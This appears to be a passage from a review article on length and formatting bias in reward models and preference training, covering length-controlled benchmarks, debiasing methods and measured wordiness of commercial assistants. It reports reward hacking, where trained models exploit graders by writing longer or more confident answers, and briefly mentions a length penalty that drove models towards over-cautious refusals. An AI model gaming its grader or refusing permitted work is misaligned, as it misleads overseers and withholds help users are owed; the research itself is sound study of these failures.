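Iterative DPO more than tripled the win rate even with length controlled, so longer answers don't explain all of the gain. But AlpacaEval's correction does not cover formatting, and its usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, strongly favours bold text, so some of the gain could come from that preference. Scores on mathematics and programming tests changed by only a few points, and PPO lowered the GSM8K score. These results don't mean the gain is illusory, since preference training of this kind isn't meant to teach mathematics, but the size of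 the real improvement remains unclear.

### Gains that remain after length control

More recent experiments use stronger models and usually control for length in some way. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 13,000 open-ended prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged its answers on Arena-Hard, which has separate sets of hard prompts and creative writing tasks. The length-controlled scores apply the same kind of correction to these judgements as style control, but only for length.

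On hard prompts, training raised the ordinary score from 15.6 to 21.0, a gain of 5.4 points. With length controlled, the score rose from 15.0 to 16.6, so about 30% of the gain remained. The margin of error on the second figure is about 1.4 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. On creative writing, the gain was 31.7 points without length control and 27.3 with it, so 86% remained.

The contrast makes sense if a reward model can teach a small model to write more attractive prose but not to solve harder problems. On a hard prompt, the small model would then mostly learn to make its answer look better, partly by making it longer. In creative writing, though, style is much of what a reader wants.

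Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 with GRPO, using the same reward model as Weng and colleagues. On Arena-Hard, average answers doubled from about 1,150 tokens to 2,350. The scores, which had no length control, rose from 66.6 to 85.8 for the smaller model and from 77.2 to 90.6 for the larger one. On AlpacaEval, where the scores do control for length, the results were much less impressive. The following table puts them beside the other length-controlled scores:

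| Model and training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | AlpacaEval | 10.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | AlpacaEval | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | AlpacaEval | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSPO | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 18.9 | 46.2 |

The Llama model had never been through preference training, so it had more to gain. The Qwen models were already fully trained assistants. With length controlled, further training did little for them outside creative writing, and it lowered the smaller model's score. That drop is uncertain because the model's answers on AlpacaEval grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, so the corrected score depends heavily on the estimated effect of length.

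Li and colleagues' second set of runs does not rely on the estimate. The researchers repeated the training but reduced each answer's reward according to how long it was relative to the other answers to the same prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model then scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard, two points more than with ordinary GRPO, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, compared with 1,171 before training. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score also rose, from 50.2 to 55.8. This model's gain on Arena-Hard therefore did not require longer answers, although ordinary training doubled their length. Better formatting could still account for some of the gain, since neither test controls for it.

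Ordinary GRPO added a surprising amount of length here, given that the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, was one of those least affected by added length in the controlled tests described earlier. But Li and colleagues used a β of only 0.001. By the formula for the best policy, a length bonus of 0.005 points would then multiply the odds of a long answer by 148, although a run of 400 steps stops far short of the best policy. GRPO's lighter penalty on the tokens of long, poor answers may have contributed too. Whatever the cause, training against a reward model that looks nearly unbiased in tests can still make answers much longer.

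The largest model in these experiments, GLM-4.7-Flash, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Weng and colleagues found that ordinary training raised its average score on three tests from 43.0 to 60.3. In another run, they gave extra credit to the shorter answers among those that the reward model already rated above average. That run raised the score to 60.0, again nearly all of the gain, and the model used 25% fewer tokens for its reasoning and answers combined than it had before either run.

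One of the three tests moved in the opposite direction. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and GLM's score on it fell from 53.0 to 40.1 under ordinary training, even as the judge's opinion of its other answers improved greatly. For Qwen3-4B, the effect depended on the grader:

| Grader used to train Qwen3-4B | IFBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.2 | 16.5 |
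| Reward model | 26.9 | 48.2 |
| AI judge with a list of criteria | 33.1 | 28.9 |
| AI judge giving one overall score | 32.9 | 23.5 |

The reward model produced the largest gain in creative writing but made the model slightly worse at following instructions. The AI judges improved both, but creative writing much less. The model's gains depended on what the grader rewarded, and a single win rate would not have shown this difference.

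Length control also matters when researchers compare training methods. *MaPPO* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 57.0% when trained with iterative DPO and 62.1% when trained with a new method. With length controlled, the figures were 33.8% and 39.1%. The correction lowered both scores by about 23 points, but the new method still led by about 5 points.

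*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did poorly on AlpacaEval. Its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model whose training data simply treated the larger model's answer as the better one. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that GPT-4o's labels favoured longer answers, so the model learned to write them and AlpacaEval's length correction lowered its score.

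Comparing only answers of similar length is the most direct check, because it needs no regression. Borisov and colleagues describe AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer under test. *reWordBench* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to score more consistently, using a stricter rule that keeps only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by three tokens or fewer. Answers chosen with the more consistent reward model, or generated by models trained with it, won 58%, 57% and 52% of these comparisons in three settings. The advantage did not come from length, but each setting had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the advantage may be small or, in the third setting, absent.

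None of these experiments covers a model as large as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, comes closest to an inside view of how a developer trades off performance against length. To train the assistant version, the developers built several DPO datasets with different limits on length and picked the best model for each limit. They compared these models by plotting performance against length and by trying them out informally, which they call a "vibe test". They then ran reinforcement learning on two candidates, the one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but was more pleasant to use. The length of such an assistant's answers therefore depends both on its graders and on which of several finished models the developers liked best.

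## What happens when the bias is removed

If assistants write long answers because graders reward length, a policy trained with a corrected grader should write shorter answers that are just as good. Removing length bias can therefore test this explanation. Researchers have corrected the preference data, the reward model's scores, its training and the finished network, with mixed results.

### Balancing the data

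Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data so that length no longer predicted the winner. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of ten tokens. If 500 winners were about 20 tokens longer than the losing answer and only 400 were about 20 tokens shorter, for example, they would drop 100 of the 500 at random. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs and ran PPO again. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary data, then for balanced data:

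| Dataset | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of length and score | Tokens after PPO | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 | 230, training failed | – |
| StackExchange | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 | 257, 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 94, 82 | 44% |

The StackExchange result is what the grader explanation predicts. PPO with the balanced reward model produced shorter answers than the SFT model, whose answers averaged 203 tokens, and the simulated annotators still preferred these shorter answers to the longer ones from ordinary PPO.

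On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which fits the earlier evidence that it had learned little besides length. But balancing also discards data, and the size of the drop may be specific to this reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite another team that repeated the procedure on WebGPT and found that accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, compared with 8.9 here.

On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, possibly because the losing answers came from prompts that asked for unhelpful replies. A reward model that learned from such pairs to favour helpful detail would still tend to score long answers higher.

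Singhal and colleagues also tried a method that does not use length. They added training pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt, so that the reward model had to learn relevance. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation between reward and length to 0.35 and slightly raised the reward model's accuracy. PPO then produced answers of 139 tokens instead of 230, which won 49% of comparisons against answers from ordinary PPO. The method therefore removed about 70% of the growth in length with no detectable loss of quality. On RLCD, however, it made answers longer and worse.

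### Subtracting the length effect

A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and lowers its score by a fixed amount per token:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \alpha \cdot \text{len}(y)$$

Singhal and colleagues scaled their length penalty to the spread of the rewards. On two of the three datasets, training then failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO.

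A fixed penalty per token corrects length bias accurately only if each extra token adds the same amount to the score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that scores from a reward model trained on dialogue data rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. For this model, a penalty that suits short answers would be too harsh on long ones.

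Locally weighted regression allows for such a curve. It estimates the typical score m for answers of about the same length and subtracts it:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - m(\text{len}(y))$$

This estimate usually mixes answers to different prompts, so subtracting it can create a bias against length. Suppose a reward model gives 4 points to both a 380-word and a 420-word answer to an essay question, and 1 point to both an 80-word and a 120-word answer to a factual question. Length doesn't affect how it scores answers to the same question, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.01 per word. After the subtraction, the 420-word essay scores about 0.4 points lower than the 380-word one.

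Lamparth and colleagues tested the method on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the only ones the reward model has to compare, the average correlation rose slightly in absolute value, from 0.10 to 0.12. Four of the five corrected reward models now favoured shorter answers. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. One of them chose a correct solution 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

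### Training the reward model to ignore length

A reward model can also learn separate scores for length and quality. ODIN, a 2024 design, has two output heads that share one network. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other not to, while their sum predicts the preference labels. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head.

Zhao and colleagues instead trained a small second network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. Writing r for the reward and r̂ for this prediction, they trained the reward model to minimise

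$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The two networks take turns, so the prediction keeps up with whatever length bias remains. The team compared this method with three others by using each reward model to label pairs for DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy and length-controlled win rates against the SFT model were as follows, in per cent:

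| Reward model | Accuracy when the winner is longer | Accuracy when the winner is shorter | Tokens after DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 254 | 58.6 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 227 | 57.7 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 244 | 58.9 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 174 | 62.2 |

The fitted curve gave both the shortest answers and the highest win rate. The penalty and ODIN made much less difference, perhaps because both assume the effect of length is linear.

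Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a causal definition of bias. A reward model is unbiased if its score for an answer would stay the same had only the length been different. Testing this directly would require a short and a long version of every answer, so they enforce a weaker condition, that scores should be distributed alike at every length. They sort answers into M bins by length and add a penalty to the loss:

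$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far two distributions differ. Wang and colleagues point out that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to be unbiased. If the longer answers in the data really are better, an accurate reward model would be penalized. A second version applies the penalty separately to winning and losing answers, which allows winners to be longer on average.

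Most of these comparisons rely on AI judges, but human judges evaluated a 2023 method that trains a small extra network to capture the length effect and discards that network before PPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, the human judges preferred the method's shorter answers to ordinary PPO's about 57% of the time.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so some methods edit its internals instead. The last step of most reward models is a weighted sum, r = w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues estimate the direction C in which h moves as an attribute such as length increases, then remove some of the weight along it:

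$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

When λ = 1, moving along C no longer affects the score. The team prepared edits for length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and other attributes, then chose which to apply to each dataset. On their test built from Arena votes, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%.

The edits also helped in training. Claude Sonnet 5 rated Qwen3-4B's answers at 4.53 out of 10 after GRPO with the edited reward model and at 4.29 with the original. The answers also showed less unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy than with the original. For a small Llama model, the edits lowered both but did not change quality.

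Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons in reward models. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the prompt. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, they replace those neurons' activity with its median over 500 examples. The edit covers under 2% of the model's neurons, mostly in its early layers. It raised most win rates after DPO but hardly shortened answers, so brevity does not explain the improvement. With one reward model, the average answer from Llama 3 8B Instruct went from 2,368 characters to 2,345.

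### Answers that need to be long

Removing a preference for length can leave a reward model with the opposite preference. Shinoda and colleagues tested locally weighted regression on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style on its easy setting, the plainer style on its hard setting, and a matching style on its normal setting. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
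|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

After the correction, style had almost no effect on GRM's scores, but FsfairX switched from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed for either model, so that figure alone would have hidden the difference.

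Removing the length bias harms answers to prompts that call for detail. In a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Yuyan Bu and colleagues separated out prompts for which annotators had preferred the longer answer. Two methods of removing the bias, balancing the data and splitting the score between two heads, each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on those prompts. PPO with the balanced reward model then produced answers of 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, and ordinary PPO's answers beat them by 45% to 25% with GPT-4o as the judge.

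Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head but learns from each prompt how much weight to give it, so the value of length depends on the question. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for ordinary PPO, and won by 37% to 28%.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer was longer fell from 80.7% to 73.6%. They argue that the model had only lost a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would score 100% on such pairs. The better win rate after DPO supports this. But some of the preferred answers were presumably longer because the prompt needed a longer answer, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length.

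### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Even a correction that shortens answers as intended can change something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: with one superficial feature suppressed, training exploits another that the reward model also favours. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 supplied the reward R, minus a length penalty:

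$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. At λ = 8, an answer 25 tokens longer than another must score 2 points higher to earn the same reward. They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where a model has to supply the answer itself. The model also gave a probability that each of its TriviaQA answers was correct.

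| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the penalty at λ = 8, answers were shorter and MMLU accuracy was unchanged. But the model got many more TriviaQA questions wrong, and its stated confidence in its answers rose. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible.

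Lamparth and colleagues explain this by saying that expressions of doubt take up words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway, so a model under pressure to be brief would drop its hedges first. They did not check whether confidence drove the rewards in these runs. The training may instead have damaged the model more generally, since stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

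The penalty at λ = 8 also removed more length than training had added. Without a penalty, training lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens. A penalty of λ = 4 returned answers to roughly their original length, with small and uncertain changes in accuracy and confidence. The clear harm came when the penalty pushed answers well below that length. The experiment is therefore better evidence about excessive penalties than about removing a habit that the grader had added.

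Removing the bias may have other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer, and they did not measure formatting. They also describe another team's experiments with a length penalty under PPO, in which the models drifted towards over-cautious refusals, though that team gave only examples, not a measured comparison.

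### Why a fixed test set cannot tell removal from relocation

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of a correction by what happens to the real quality of the policy's answers and to superficial features other than the target:

| Real quality | Other features stay the same | Another feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
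| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a label for corrections whose outcome depends on which dataset the developer used to estimate the bias.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish between successful removal, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. In their proof, the reward is the sum of three features: length, a second superficial feature such as confidence, and real quality. The correction removes length, and because the three features are unrelated in the test collection, it appears equally successful in all four cases.

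Its effect in training depends on how the features go together in the starting model's answers. If ρ is the correlation between length and quality in those answers, with both on a common scale, deleting length changes the trained policy's quality by

$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

The correction improves quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and reduces it if they tend to be better. It likewise raises or lowers confidence if confidence is correlated with length. The test collection contains no information about these correlations, so the same reward model with the same correction can fall into any of the four categories without any change in its test scores. Even the true quality of every answer in the collection would not show which category applies.

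The proof assumes that the test answers differ from those the starting model writes. With a sample of the starting model's own answers and a known β, one could estimate the outcome of training by weighting each answer by exp(R/β), but the estimate becomes unreliable if training leads to answers that the starting model rarely produced.

The categories also count any change in another superficial feature as contamination, even a welcome one. In the proof's example, confidence falls when the reward for length disappears. Likewise, if a model uses bold text mostly in long answers, removing a length bonus will also reduce bold text. Under Lamparth and colleagues' scheme, that would be a contaminated success at best, though many readers would be glad of both changes.

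Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported both the change in quality and the changes in other superficial features, which are needed to show that a bias was removed successfully. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of these failures appeared only in their own retests, including one of a method that three of the same researchers had helped develop. Another twelve works reported better answers but did not adequately track changes in other features, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the effect on quality. Most of these methods may still work, since they found missing evidence far more often than failure.

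The remedy is to use the corrected reward model, either to choose among sampled answers or in a short training run, and measure the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Liu and colleagues did part of this in their GRPO experiment, which measured quality and sycophancy as well as length.

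### What the corrections reveal about the source

Several of these experiments recorded answer lengths before training, after training with an ordinary reward model, and after training with a corrected one:

| Policy | Correction | Before | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | local regression | 1,968 characters | 2,368 | 1,929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | local regression | 1,507 characters | 1,931 | 1,522 |
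| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | edited weights | 274 words | 331 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO | edited weights | 301 words | 318 | 291 |

The first two rows come from Shinoda and colleagues, who used FsfairX, and the last two from Liu and colleagues. In each case the correction removed most or all of the growth in length and largely preserved the benefits of training. The length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval was 26.1% before DPO, 37.8% after DPO with the ordinary reward model and 43.1% with the corrected one. This is strong evidence that the grader caused the growth in length during this stage of training.

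We can learn little from this about the models' starting length. Llama 3 8B Instruct already wrote nearly 2,000 characters per answer, and its answers stayed about that long with the correction. Its developer had already post-trained it, so that length could come from earlier graders, example answers or pretraining.

Shorter answers are also weak evidence about what caused the long ones when the correction favours brevity, because a strong enough length penalty would shorten answers whatever the cause. The same concern applies to FsfairX with local regression, which favoured plain answers on RM-Bench. Balancing the data is a cleaner test because it removes a signal without adding a penalty, but its results varied widely across Singhal and colleagues' three datasets.

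These experiments also don't rule out a character trait, since the persona selection model predicts shorter answers too once length is no longer rewarded. Side effects might be more informative, since a curt character might also be more confident. But shorter, more confident answers could also result from a reward model that rewards confidence, or from a starting model whose shorter answers already contained fewer hedges.

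## Assistants in use: measured habits and developers' own accounts

The experiments so far used graders that researchers could inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs secret, so the evidence about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini comes from the assistants' answers and from what the companies publish about them.

### Excess length on simple questions

Borisov and colleagues sent their 304 prompts to 76 models. Sixty of the prompts contain almost no information (":)", "help" or "42"), 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each group, the team took a model's median number of characters beyond the minimal answer, then averaged the three medians. The count leaves out Markdown symbols. These are some of the results, in characters:

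| Model | Average | Near-empty prompts | Facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 | 79 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 | 133 | 181 | 286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
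| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66 | 139 | 59 | 2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average of the 76 models. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a comparison with the other planets and the diameter in miles and kilometres. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 added bulleted facts, and DeepSeek finished with a summary.

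Newer models tended to be slightly wordier. Among the 57 with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than one time in ten.

Individual developers' models changed far more than this, and in both directions. OpenAI's average rose from 23 characters with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 253 with GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 87 with GPT-5.2. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, was the wordiest model in the test, and GLM-4.7, two versions later, was the fourth tersest. Human writing can't have changed that much between the two releases, so Z.AI must have changed something, whether its training data, its graders or its default settings.

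Turning on a model's reasoning had no consistent effect on the excess length of its visible answers. It made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, halved the excess for DeepSeek V3.2 and tripled it for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

Wordiness also depends on the question. GPT-5 exceeded the minimal answer by about 9 characters on factual questions but by 273 on the near-empty prompts, where a short request for clarification would do. Borisov and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to offer something substantive even when the user has provided almost no information. In one of their examples, DeepSeek V3.2 received the prompt "1". Its visible reasoning included the option of asking what the user wanted, but ended with a plan to give facts about the number in order to be "helpful and engaging". It also mentioned an instruction to be helpful, although the team had sent no system prompt.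 This seems to fit the character explanation, in which the assistant is eager to help, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what caused its answer.

Some of the extra length may come from uncertainty. Borisov and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) in which GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even when told to be concise. Models' wordy answers were often less accurate than their concise ones, and wordiness was correlated with statistical signs of uncertainty. If models were wordy simply because training rewarded length, there would be no reason to expect that correlation.

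Because the team used no system prompt, these figures describe the models' trained defaults, which may differ from what people see in a chat application. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 are not included.

### Formatting, and requests for plain prose

*Feedback Forensics* tracks length and formatting between model generations by a different method. An AI annotator looks at two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the one that shows more of a trait, such as verbosity. The score is the share of pairs in which it picks the model under study, minus the share in which it picks the other model. A score of 1 would mean that the model's answer showed more of the trait every time. These are the scores for three versions of Gemini, compared with GPT-4o:

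| Model | More verbose | More bold and italics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Gemini 3 Pro was much less wordy than its predecessor, consistent with Borisov and colleagues' figures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed more than half of that reduction. The amount of bold and italic text barely changed. Length and formatting can therefore change separately, even though a model's longer answers usually have more formatting.

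Users can avoid most of the formatting by asking for plain paragraphs. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models from five developers write essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. Half the prompts included an instruction to write in flowing paragraphs without headers, bullets, bold text or lists. With that instruction, eleven models used no Markdown, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used 0.9 Markdown features per 1,000 words. GPT-5.4 used none even without the instruction.

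Em dashes were harder to remove. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words in ordinary essays and 9.1 in those meant to be plain prose. Some models kept using them even when a further instruction explicitly prohibited them. Freeburg argues that the em dash is a remnant of Markdown. On this view, models learn from heavily formatted web text to mark boundaries between ideas, and when they can't use headers or bullets, they use the em dash because it is the only such mark that ordinary prose allows.

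The argument is speculative, because the em dash has no function in Markdown and plenty of human writers like it. Eight published essays that Freeburg used for comparison averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.3 to 17. Meta's Llama models used none under either condition, so training on formatted web text does not always produce the habit. Freeburg accepts this and attributes the differences between models to their later training. The theory fits Breunig's complaint that Fable 5 kept writing in lists after it stopped using bullets, but neither observation establishes that a remnant of list-writing is the cause.

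The fact that assistants readily drop Markdown when asked is weak evidence about why they use it. A model with an obliging character would stop using lists on request, and so would a model whose graders had rewarded both lists and following instructions.

### Identifying a model by its style

If assistants differ this much in length and layout, a program should be able to tell them apart. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to identify which model wrote each one, then tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They repeated the training and testing with altered versions of the answers to find out which features distinguished the models.

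| What the classifier saw | Correct identifications (%) |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with all text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1 |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8 |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

A classifier could identify the model from formatting alone almost three times in four. ChatGPT often put headings above sections and bolded the key point of each list item, while many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headers. Removing the formatting and punctuation lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two percentage points, because the choice of words carries nearly all of the same information. In a separate test on four smaller open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt limited answers to one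 100-word paragraph, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found that it is fairly easy to identify which model wrote a text. Layout is part of a broader style that each model keeps even when a user asks for something plainer.

Some of that style passes from one model to another through example answers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two families apart 96.5% of the time before this fine-tuning and 59.8% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. The team also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, most of the recognisable style came from the example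 answers rather than the base model.

Commercial models may have acquired some habits this way from another assistant's answers, without any grader rewarding those habits. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on other models' answers and then gave it Grok's, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose among the models it was trained on, so the result shows a resemblance but does not prove that xAI, Grok's developer, used ChatGPT's answers.

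### What developers ask for

OpenAI has at times explicitly asked its models to use formatting. Its 2024 rules for models made Markdown and a talkative style the default in interactive use. Developers could turn this off to get minimal formatting and only the content they requested. Under these rules, a chat model that wrote at length in Markdown was doing roughly what OpenAI had asked, although the rules did not call for bullets in every answer.

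GPT-5, by contrast, does not use Markdown in its final answers by default when accessed through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies build on its models. The reason is that some applications cannot display Markdown. *FYI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes this from the company's prompting guide, which also includes an instruction for developers who want lists and tables. The no-Markdown default probably explains why GPT-5.4's essays contained none in Freeburg's test, which also used the API.

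The formatting instruction can lose its effect in a long conversation. Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models*, a help page for the university's own chat service, warns that the model may go back to plain text. It passes on OpenAI's advice to repeat the instruction every three to five messages. Here the model formats less as the instruction loses its effect, so a modern assistant does not always drift towards bullets without one.

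OpenAI also lets developers adjust the length of answers. GPT-5's verbosity can be set to low, medium or high, according to an OpenAI guide for startups, and The Decoder reports that the setting affects the final answer independently of how long the model reasons. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI keeps medium as the default but recommends starting with low for concise answers. Since OpenAI can evidently adjust length, the usual length of GPT-5.5's answers is partly a product decision. The company does not explain how it chose the medium level, and it may have relied on the same preferences for longer answers that appear in public votes.

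OpenAI has adjusted smaller habits too. Freeburg notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged changing how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to users' preferences.

Anthropic's instructions for Claude, by contrast, mostly discourage heavy formatting. In an earlier system prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to use bullets or numbered lists in reports, documents or explanations unless the user asked for one. In the prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic kept a similar rule and, as Breunig's comparison shows, advised Claude to put the items in an ordinary sentence instead. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic allows lists when the content has enough parts for them to help. It still bans bullets when Claude declines a request, because prose softens the refusal, and explains that formatting can make a personal conversation feel too formal.

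Anthropic has also added guidance about length. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, points out new instructions in the April 2026 prompt to avoid overwhelming people with long answers and to keep caveats short. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, the model should give a high-level summary unless the user wants depth, and every word should add something.

These rules support the earlier inference that Anthropic was working against habits it did not want in its chat application. They do not prove that training went wrong, because API customers use the same model and may prefer structured output, and a system prompt is an easy way to adapt the model for conversation.

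A system prompt is also an uneven record of a model's habits, because a missing rule is poor evidence that a habit has gone. Opus 4.6's prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped this rule for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed the new model no longer needed it. The rule was also missing from Fable 5's prompt but returned in Fable 5.1's. Breunig guesses that the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late.

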